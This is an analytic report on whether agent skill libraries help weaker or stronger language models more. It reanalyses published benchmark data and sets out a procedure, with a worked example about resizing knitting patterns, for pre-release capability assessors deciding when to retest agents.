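A line fitted to twelve models may have fewer than twelve independent points, because some of the models may be versions of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted models' test scores much better by using information about which models descended from which. If one Claude model gains little from skills because of how Anthropic trains its models to use them, other Claude models may gain little for the same reason.

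A standard formula converts m related models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × correlation]

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged the same software, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.52. By the formula, the five were equivalent to only 1.6 independent models.

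The correlation has to be between gains, and it may differ greatly from the correlation between answers. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.90 between the individual answers of sibling models but only 0.46 between their overall scores. Resampling tasks doesn't help with this problem either, because it doesn't add models. *OmniVCBench* (2026), which compares eleven models, notes that resampling its source papers still leaves only eleven model points.

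Models in the same family are good to compare with each other because they share training, but that also makes it a problem to count each one as new evidence that stronger models in general gain more. It is safer to compare gains within each family and then treat each family as one data point. Three families of four models each therefore give three data points for the general claim, which is very few.

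### Fixing the analysis in advance

Rerunning an agent experiment costs less than recruiting human subjects, so researchers can easily try many versions and report the one that worked. If they compare ten independent pairs of models with no true differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one pair looks significant at the 5% level. Trying different harnesses, libraries and scores adds more chances for a false positive. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) compared 2,430 reasonable ways to set up a simulation of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on someone's estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction.

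The remedy is to publish a plan before the main runs. The plan should specify the model pairs, which model in each pair counts as stronger, the frozen library, the tasks, the number of trials, the score and the equivalence margin. It should also include rules for crashed runs and for when to stop, because adding trials until a result becomes significant raises the risk of a false positive. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot tests. If the plan includes several pairs, the test should correct for the number of comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction across every pair of models, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

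A plan is most convincing when the researchers couldn't have seen the results before writing it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its whole protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. Researchers testing a skill library could likewise freeze the library and tasks now, then run the main comparison on the next small and large models from each developer.

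## Reading the published results

Two data sets from June 2026, SkillsBench and Shaposhnikov and colleagues' study of about 500 published skills, are large enough to compare many models with and without skills. Both papers present their results as evidence that skills help cheaper models catch up. A robotics study from November 2026 seems to show the opposite. The correlations, family comparisons and counts of pairs below were calculated for this report from the published scores.

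### How SkillsBench chose its tasks

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from software engineering to natural science. A specialist working without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of them and more than four hours for 28. Li and colleagues selected the tasks from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Each task has its own sandbox, human-written instructions, a set of skills, a reference solution and a test script that determines whether the agent passed. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to discover them. Automatic checks reject skills that contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs.

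Li and colleagues ran 18 pairings of model and harness three times on every task in both arms, for 9,396 runs in total. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, with gains from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

The average gain of 16.6 points was measured with good skills on tasks that suit them. Reviewers tried each candidate task with and without its skills, and rejected it if the skills made no measurable difference. The skills also scored an average of 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for community skills in general. Li's survey of changing skill libraries cites a test of 49 public software skills in which the average gain was only 1.2% and 39 of the skills produced no improvement. The selection may also affect comparisons between models, because reviewers kept a task only if its skills helped the agents they tried.

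The ten most improved tasks account for 7.7 of the 16.6 points gained. Their average pass rate rose from 2.6% to 69.6%, while the other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average. In one of the ten, the agent must find river stations at risk of flooding. Only 1.9% of runs passed without the skill, because the agents improvised a statistical method. With the skill, which gives the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the functions that fit it, 68.5% passed. Hardly any model could produce the right procedure for these ten tasks unaided, so differences between models there mostly reflect how well each one found and used the skill.

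### Fifteen models in one harness

The 15 OpenHands pairings are the fairest comparison in the data set. They are listed here from the lowest baseline to the highest:

| Model | No skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 4.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 | 20.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 41.7% | +18.8 | 24.4% |
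| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | +23.2 | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | +17.2 | 23.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | +23.3 | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | +11.5 | 16.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | +20.6 | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | +13.6 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | +7.1 | 12.1% |
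| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 32.6% |

The correlation between baseline and gain is −0.14. With 15 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the data are compatible with either weak or strong models gaining moderately more. The five models with the lowest baselines gained 16.0 points on average, the middle five 18.9 and the top five 12.3.

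Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changes the correlation to −0.48, which would suggest that skills help weaker models more, though the interval still barely includes zero. Removing the weakest model from a test of how weak models do is also hard to justify.

The correlation between baseline and gain also depends on the scale used to measure gain. Across all 15 models, it is +0.18 for normalized gain and −0.30 for the gain in log-odds, though neither is clearly different from zero.

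The small downward trend in points could be mostly chance. A model that starts 10 points higher gains 0.9 points less on average, and chance errors in the baselines alone would produce a decline of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Comparing models within a family removes some of the other differences between them. The last column below divides each model's gain by its loading rate before subtracting, which estimates the difference among runs that opened a skill:

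| Family | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference of gains | Difference per run that opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, +17.2 | V4 Pro, +23.2 | +6.0 | +6.8 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, +16.8 | M3, +23.3 | +6.5 | +10.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini, +11.5 | GPT-5.5, +15.8 | +4.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6, +13.6 | Opus 4.8, +8.4 | −5.2 | −5.3 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash Lite, +4.1 | 3.5 Flash, +7.1 | +3.0 | +3.9 |

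The stronger model gained more in four of the five families. Each difference is small compared with its likely error of at least 4 points. Counting each family as one data point, the average difference is +2.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 9. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as the strongest Gemini model instead, the average rises to 5.3 but the interval widens to between −4 and 14.

GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 mini seems to come from opening skills more often. GPT-5.5 opened them in 92% of its runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 62.5%, but the estimated benefit of an opened skill was about the same for both. The DeepSeek and MiniMax pairs are better evidence that a stronger model benefits more from a skill's text.

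Run errors weaken the Claude comparison. Sonnet 4.6 lost 9.8% of its runs to errors, mainly commands that timed out, and SkillsBench counts those runs as failures. Sonnet had about two thirds of all such errors in the benchmark. If the lost runs would have passed as often as its others, Sonnet's true gain from skills was between 13 and 24 points, depending on how many of the lost runs had skills. Correcting for this would either leave the gap in the Claude comparison about the same or widen it.

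### Small models and other models' baselines

Li and colleagues compare MiniMax M2.7 with GLM 5.1 as well as with M3. M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM scored 32.7% without them. The margin is about six runs out of 261, so M2.7 may not really be ahead, but the two scores are close enough to call a match.

However, GLM scored 58.4% with its own skills. As with M3, the skills widened the stronger model's lead, this time from 14.6 to 23.5 points.

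The 15 models in the table form 105 pairs. In 77 of them, the model with the lower baseline scored higher with skills than the other did without. But the weaker model gained more than the stronger one in only 60 pairs, or 57%, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. Weaker models often match stronger models' baselines because the average gain is large compared with the differences between many of the baselines.

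### Five hundred published skills

Shaposhnikov and colleagues work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, so it has a commercial interest in showing that skills work. They sampled popular skills from about 100 organisations in that registry. Agents wrote the tasks, and other agents checked that the requests didn't give away the marking scheme. The experiment produced about 38,000 valid runs. In the arm with skills, the harness notified each agent that relevant skills were installed, which made them much easier to notice.

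One of the skills teaches that `huggingface-cli`, a command-line program for sharing AI models, is now called `hf`. A task asks the agent to repair a script full of old commands. The agent kept using the old name without the skill and switched to the new one with it. The marks for following the skill mostly measure this kind of knowledge.

Scores for reaching the goal had little room to rise because most models scored between 85 and 93 out of 100 without skills. Many exceeded 95 with them. Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.2 points for reaching the goal, compared with 36.9 for following the skill. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that their automatic method didn't produce tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

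Their main conclusion about model size is that smaller models gain more. These are the gains in overall score within each family, with the models ordered by baseline. The last column gives the normalized gain in the marks for reaching the goal:

| Family | Models, weakest first | Overall gains | Normalized gain, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 19.7, 22.1, 18.1, 16.2 | 52%, 71%, 63%, 63% |
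| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 18.9, 14.8, 13.9 | 55%, 48%, 56% |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash Lite, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash | 13.0, 20.0, 18.1, 15.5 | 26%, 55%, 60%, 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Flash, Pro | 16.5, 18.4 | 55%, 62% |
| Nemotron 3 | Nano 30B, Super 120B | 5.5, 8.2 | 8%, 0% |

Gains decline steadily from the weakest model to the strongest only in the GPT-5.4 family. In the Claude and Gemini families, they rise and then fall, and in the other two families the stronger model gains more. Across all 19 models, the correlation between baseline and overall gain is +0.63, whereas we would expect a negative correlation from the conclusion. Without the two Nemotron models, the correlation drops to +0.18.

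The models fall into two groups by normalized gain, a split that isn't visible in the averages. On the marks for reaching the goal, 13 of the 19 models closed between 48% and 71% of their distance to a perfect score. The other six (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the two Nemotron models, MiniMax 2.7, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Kimi K2.6) closed 29% or less. On the marks for following the skill, the same higher group closed 49% to 72% and the lower group 8% to 33%. Baseline strength doesn't fully explain the split, since Kimi started level with Sonnet, which is in the higher group. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suspect that the models that followed skills poorly had little relevant training data.

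### One library and two rounds of feedback

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* looks at what models do with a library once their first attempt has failed. Eight models wrote programs for a simulated robot that had to do five jobs, such as hanging a wrench on a hook or plugging in a USB-C cable. All of them could use the same general skills, plus scripts from a human expert's solution. The simulator ran each program, and the agent revised it after reading a report, for up to two rounds. The scores below are averages over the five jobs on layouts the agent had not seen:

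| Model | First program | Best within two rounds | New code in first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |

The four models began within 2 points of each other and ended 28 points apart. The models that improved most also wrote the largest share of new code and made larger edits later. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 typically changed more than 100 lines at a time, while Sonnet 5 changed 27. How much a model thought was almost unrelated to how much it improved.

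This is good evidence that models can differ greatly in how well they repair a program built from the same skills. It doesn't show how much each model gained from the library, because the researchers reduced the library only for Opus 5 and never tested the other models without it. A model that debugs better could outperform the others in the same way with no skills at all.

The researchers call the successful models "stronger", which is also a little circular. Opus 5.5 had the best first program, at 67%, but improved by only 10 points. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship, but it improved by only 5 points. The harness may have contributed to that small gain, since GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex while the Claude models ran in Claude Code.

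Most of the difference comes from two of the five jobs. Opus 5 went from 22% to 60% at hanging the wrench and from 0% to 100% at plugging in the cable, and these gains account for nearly all of its 29-point improvement. GPT-6 Sol rose from 33% to 53% overall but improved only at plugging in the cable. On two other jobs, most runs reached their target with the first program and stopped there, so they provide little evidence about repair.

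### Levelling and amplifying

One argument for levelling is that a weak model is missing more procedures than a strong one, so a skill file that supplies them should help it more. The falling gains in the GPT-5.4 family and among the stronger Claude models fit this. Li lists four earlier systems, three with reports of larger relative gains or smaller gaps for weaker models. The fourth system's main result was on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the frontier model that taught it had a smaller relative improvement.

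Li grades this pattern C on a scale from A to D, meaning that several results agree but no clean controlled test has isolated the cause. The studies also used different harnesses and context limits, so Li treats the pattern as a hypothesis for people deploying agents. Li says rare, specialised skills can reverse the pattern because strong models reliably find the right skill and weak ones don't.

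Some people think skills help strong models more than weak ones, because an agent has to recognise when a skill applies, adapt it and notice when the result is wrong, and a strong model is better at all three. The DeepSeek and MiniMax pairs, the Nemotron results and SkillForgeBench's scores for fully completed tasks support this view. Li's survey also describes SkillFlow-Bench, in which agents build and revise their own skills over a series of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62.7% to 71.1%, Kimi K2.5 gained 0.6 points despite using skills in two thirds of its runs, and GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6.0 points. Because every agent wrote its own library, the SkillFlow-Bench results reflect both the ability to write skills and the ability to use them.

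Levelling can be a ceiling effect, and amplification can come from a few very weak models that struggle to operate as agents at all. Both explanations are partly right, but neither accounts for the DeepSeek and MiniMax pairs, where the weaker models were competent enough to gain about 17 points and the stronger ones were far from a ceiling.

### Twelve models in both studies

Twelve models appear both in SkillsBench's OpenHands runs and in the 500-skill study, so their gains can show how much depends on the tasks and scoring:

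| Model | Gain in SkillsBench | Gain in the 500-skill study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 25.7 | 20.3 |
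| Kimi K2.6 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.8 | 11.7 |

The two sets of gains have a correlation of only 0.14. Kimi K2.6 has the fourth-largest gain of the 15 OpenHands models in SkillsBench and the second-smallest of the 19 in the other study. Without Kimi, the correlation is 0.47.

Within each model family, however, the gains follow the same order in both studies. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7, which gained more than Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than 3.5 Flash, which gained more than 3.1 Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more than V4 Flash. If the order within each family were random, the studies would match this closely one time in 72. Nobody predicted the pattern in advance, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence. The agreement is still striking because the studies used such different tasks and scoring, and ran the Claude and DeepSeek models in different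 harnesses.

Much of the dispute may therefore come from which models people compare. Both studies show levelling between Sonnet and Opus but amplification between the two DeepSeek models. The table doesn't show why the families differ, though training on how to use skills and how much each model already knew are both plausible reasons.

### How much the task and the score explain

The average gain from skills depends on the type of task. In SkillsBench, it ranges from 9.7 points in mathematics and operations research to 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues think skills help most in fields where models saw few specialised procedures in training. But a field's name is a poor guide to how much skills will help. In the 500-skill study, Shaposhnikov and colleagues measured the gain by how well agents followed the skill, and scientific computing had the second-smallest gain of 14 fields.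 They found that skills with a definite workflow, such as the steps for editing a video, helped more than skills with general advice.

A large average gain for a type of task doesn't show which models benefit most. SkillsBench's ten most improved tasks would be a good place to look, because almost every model failed them without skills. If Li's caution about rare skills is right, the stronger models should gain more on those tasks than on the rest. The files from all 9,396 runs are public, so anyone can check this.

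The score's ceiling explains much of the levelling between models in the 500-skill study. Haiku 4.5 gained 7.7 marks for reaching the goal and Opus 4.8 gained 4.2, but Opus closed a larger share of its remaining distance to the maximum score. A ceiling can't explain the Claude results in SkillsBench, because Opus 4.8 passed only 54.1% of the tasks with skills and its normalized gain was also lower than Sonnet's.

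Skills can also help a strong model finish with less work, which a pass rate doesn't measure. In SkillsBench, skills cut the average cost of an Opus 4.8 run from $22.70 to $14.02, and of an Opus 4.7 run from $10.99 to $6.37. Opus 4.7 also used 38% fewer tokens with skills, but MiniMax M2.7 used almost twice as many.

### The library and a minimum level of competence

Neither data set can show how much the results depend on the library, because every model received the same skills for a given task. The rewritten spreadsheet skill in *Skill Transfer* showed that the effect could be large. SkillsBench's skills passed expert review, while the 500-skill study used popular skills largely as published. That may be one reason a model such as Kimi did so much better in SkillsBench, but Kimi also ran in different agent software, OpenHands there and Claude Code in the other study.

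The idea that an agent needs a minimum level of competence to benefit from skills has better support. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 45.7 out of 100 for reaching goals that most models reached easily, and skills raised that by 4.3. They didn't raise the score of the larger model in the same family at all. An agent that can't reliably edit files and run commands has little use for advice about which command to run. Removing the weakest models also shifts the correlations in both data sets toward levelling.

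But you can't tell from the baseline score where that minimum is. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 started only 2 points above Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and gained four times as much. Some of the gap is because M2.7 opened a skill in 70% of its runs and Flash Lite in only 46%. But even among the runs that opened one, the estimated benefit was about 24 points for M2.7 and 9 for Flash Lite.

A better way to find the minimum would be to test the component abilities separately, with short tasks that require a model to open a file, follow five written steps or correct a failed command. An experimenter could then check whether the models that fail those tests are the ones that gain little from skills. Until somebody does this, studies that include very weak models should report their results with and without those models.

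## Using the result to judge an agent before release

A developer who tests an agent before release can use only the skills that exist at the time. Users can install others later without telling the developer. Anyone judging what the agent can do therefore needs to know which later events could make their verdict out of date. Comparing how much weak and strong models gain from the same library helps predict which events would do so.

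### What each finding means after release

If weak and strong models gain about equally, publishing one good skill can raise the score of every model able to use it. That includes models released a year ago and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The developer can't recall those copies, and testing the next model more carefully won't help, so somebody has to monitor the skills people publish.

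If only strong models gain from skills, a new skill changes little for weak models, but each new model may get results from an old library that no earlier model could. The developer should then keep a fixed copy of the library and test every new model with it, including small ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, which gives a rough idea of when an open model might use the same library equally well. But a model's general strength doesn't determine how well it uses skills, as the comparison of Kimi K2.6 with Sonnet 4.6 showed.

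If a large gain needs both good skills and a strong model, changing either one can matter. In the earlier invented example, skills raise the weak model's score from 10 to 12 and the strong model's from 30 to 60. A developer who tested the skills only on the weak model, and the strong model only without skills, would expect the strong model with skills to score about 32, but it would score 60.

### More skills than anyone can test

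Less than a year after Anthropic introduced the skill format, Li and colleagues had counted about two million public skills. The same skill may appear in several collections, but even a tenth of that number would be too many to test. SkillsBench runs each task six times per model. At that rate, testing all two million skills on just one task with one model would take about 12 million runs.

Liu and colleagues found that agents are poor at searching large skill collections, so they don't automatically benefit from most of these skills. But a person who knows what the agent needs can pick a skill and install it, so an assessor shouldn't count on poor searching as a safeguard. Marketplace screening can fail too. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major agent marketplace and stole passwords and other data from users.

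In SkillsBench, models scored lower when they used skills they had written themselves. But in the WikiSkill experiments, where models could practise and revise, a small model gained more from a larger model's skills than from its own. By writing skills, a strong new model can therefore extend what older, weaker models can do without any change to their weights, so its release is a reason to retest them too.

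### Whether an assessor needs to know the location

One could object that only the total capability matters. If an agent can do something dangerous, the harm is the same whether the know-how was in its skill library or in the model's weights. OpenAI describes its threshold this way in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 assessment that credits the model Astra with certain cybersecurity abilities "with the right tools and access".

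For the release decision itself, an assessor who can take only one measurement should test the strongest agent with the strongest library. But that single score is a poor guide to what will happen after release. Suppose the strong model scores 60 with skills. The skills might add 30 points to the strong model and 2 to the weak one, or they might add 16 to both. The verdict on the strong agent is the same either way, but in the second case the published skills matter much more for the weak models already in circulation, and removing them would do less to limit the strong one.

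The comparison is useful mainly for deciding which tests can wait, because with two million skills, nobody can retest every agent after every new skill and every new model. It is still a forecast, and results from a library of spreadsheet skills may be a poor guide to which models would benefit from a laboratory protocol.

### What evaluators already do about tools

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean trying to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or scaffolding (roughly what this reference calls a harness). *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes a 2023 report that treated such improvements as "post-training enhancements" and measured each by how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found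 gains equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute. A single multiplier can mislead if the same skill library helps a strong model much more than a weak one.

The institute also notes that malicious users differ in technical ability and prompt-writing expertise. A published skill reduces those differences because a beginner can install what an expert wrote.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the closest precedent for the crossed experiment. It tested four versions of its scaffold with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With GPT-4, the success rate was 30% for the simplest version and 38% for the most elaborate, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4, and warns that equal effort on GPT-3.5 might have helped that model more. Testing a weaker model with skills written for a stronger one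 can produce the same bias.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, from "real" ones. It says evaluators should fix every spurious failure, but may leave real ones in the final score after an honest attempt to remove them. A model that lacks facts or advice for a particular task has a real failure, because no single text added to every prompt would fix it. That was reasonable in 2024, but with a skill library, the harness can load different advice for each kind of task. Some failures that METR would have called real may now disappear once somebody writes a skill for the task.

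Company frameworks differ in how directly they address skill libraries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, requires tests with the best available scaffolds. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, which could plausibly include adding a powerful new library. The wording may change soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Adding new skills to a model already on sale does not in itself trigger the extra analysis.

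The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the EU work together on evaluation, doesn't yet have a common method for evaluating agents. Its evaluators do agree, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the goal. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of may need to adapt the prompt to that model. The document doesn't cover tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere, including to a US draft on which NIST invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

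The elicitation guidance from METR, the AI Security Institute, the International Network and OpenAI does not call for running several models with one fixed skill library. Laboratories could do this without much extra preparation, because they often release models in families. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers a flagship model and two cheaper ones, which could all be tested with the same library.

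### A procedure for the assessor

1. State the claim before running anything. "The small model can't do this" is too vague. A testable version names the model, harness, type of task, budget and success rate, and says which skills the claim allows.
2. Look for the strongest library, which may not be the most popular one. Search public collections, ask a specialist to write skills, and have a strong model draft some. Choose between them on practice tasks, and put the text directly into the context in one arm so that a model's poor searching doesn't hide its ability.
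3. Run the model ladder with and without the library. Include older models and a current open-weight model, because a published skill could reach those too.
4. Improve the skills for weak models before reporting that they can't do the task. The rewritten spreadsheet skill in *Skill Transfer* shows how much this can change. Keep one common version for comparing gains, and also tune a version for each model to find out how well that model can do.
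5. Test the final versions on unseen tasks. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the number of tasks usually matters more than the percentage.
6. Report the best score for each model, its uncertainty and the causes of the remaining failures. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It also suggests having another team try, which is more convincing than the declaration.
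7. Write down what would trigger a retest.

For step 4, METR's guidelines also suggest that evaluators can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. This keeps the work manageable, but under the second condition evaluators can stop while further improvement is still likely, and they should say so in the report.

The assessor should retest the agent when there is a new model, a new skill that addresses a recorded cause of failure, a harness update that changes how agents load skills, or a stronger model that could rewrite the library. The assessor should also set a fixed date for a retest, in case they miss one of these events. New skills deserve the most attention if all the models gained from the skill library, while new models deserve the most if only the strong ones did.

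OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly has the company record foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends forecasting improvements, monitoring them and rerunning evaluations as conditions change. The AI Security Institute's study of 177,000 tools for AI agents showed that public tools can be monitored on a large scale.

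### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release three agents, Small, Medium and Large, and wants to tell customers not to use Small for resizing knitting patterns. Each task gives the agent a sweater pattern, a new chest measurement and the number of stitches per 10 cm. A program checks whether the new stitch counts produce the right measurements and whether the pieces fit together.

The assessors write the claim as "Small resizes fewer than 20% of patterns correctly, even with skills". They set aside 60 practice patterns and 200 test patterns, and find a popular public skill. All three agents run in the same harness, with one attempt per pattern. These are the invented results on the test patterns:

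| Agent | No skills | Public skill | Repaired common skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 9% | 38% |
| Medium | 12% | 35% | 55% |
| Large | 30% | 71% | 74% |

With the public skill, the claim looks well supported. Small scored 9%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 13%. Large gained 41 points and Small gained 5, a difference of 36 points, with an interval from 26 to 46 if the four scores are treated as independent. An assessor who stopped here would conclude that Small can't do the task and that the know-how is mostly in the model.

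In the practice runs, Small usually calculates the new width correctly but doesn't make the total number of stitches divisible by eight when a motif repeats every eight stitches. Large makes this adjustment without prompting. The assessors add the rule to the skill, along with a check that the seams match, and test the changes on the practice patterns over two rounds.

With the repaired skill, Small gains 34 points and Large gains 44, so the difference is now 10 points (interval −1 to 21). The assessors also tune a version of the skill for Small alone, which raises Small's score on the test patterns to 46% (interval 39% to 53%). They use the common skill to compare the agents and the tuned version to judge the claim about Small.

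Their written conclusion could be:

The claim is false. With a skill tuned for it, Small resized 46% of 200 unseen patterns correctly (95% interval 39% to 53%). When all agents used the same repaired skill, Large gained 10 points more than Small, but the interval (−1 to 21) includes zero, so Large may not use the skill better. With the public skill, Large had appeared to gain 36 points more than Small because that skill omitted steps that Large often took anyway. Other small models may also benefit from the repaired skill, but we did not test them. We recommend repeating the test when a new small model comes out, when someone publishes a script that calculates stitch counts, or after six months.

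The company can publish the repaired skill, which will help knitters. If the capability were dangerous, the assessors would have written the kind of file they were worried about, so they should keep the skill private and publish only what outsiders need to judge the test.

### Why a fixed library gives a lower bound

A model's best possible score is the highest it could reach with any library that somebody might write. The assessor tries only a few of those libraries, so

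best possible score ≥ true score with the best library tested

In the example, Small could complete about 46% of such patterns with the tuned skill. A better skill might raise that to 60%, but the tested skill would still work for the same model in the same harness. OpenAI's two frameworks apply the same reasoning to elicitation in general, treating a single attempt as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

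The bound applies to true scores, so a lucky test or a leaked answer can make the measured figure too high. Ordinary users may also not do as well, because a bad skill can give worse results than no skill. An assessor who wants to know the typical benefit should test typical skills instead.

It also doesn't bound the difference of gains (one model's gain minus another's), because a better library could raise either model's gain more. In the knitting example, two rounds of repairs cut the difference from 36 points to 10, and a third could increase or decrease it.
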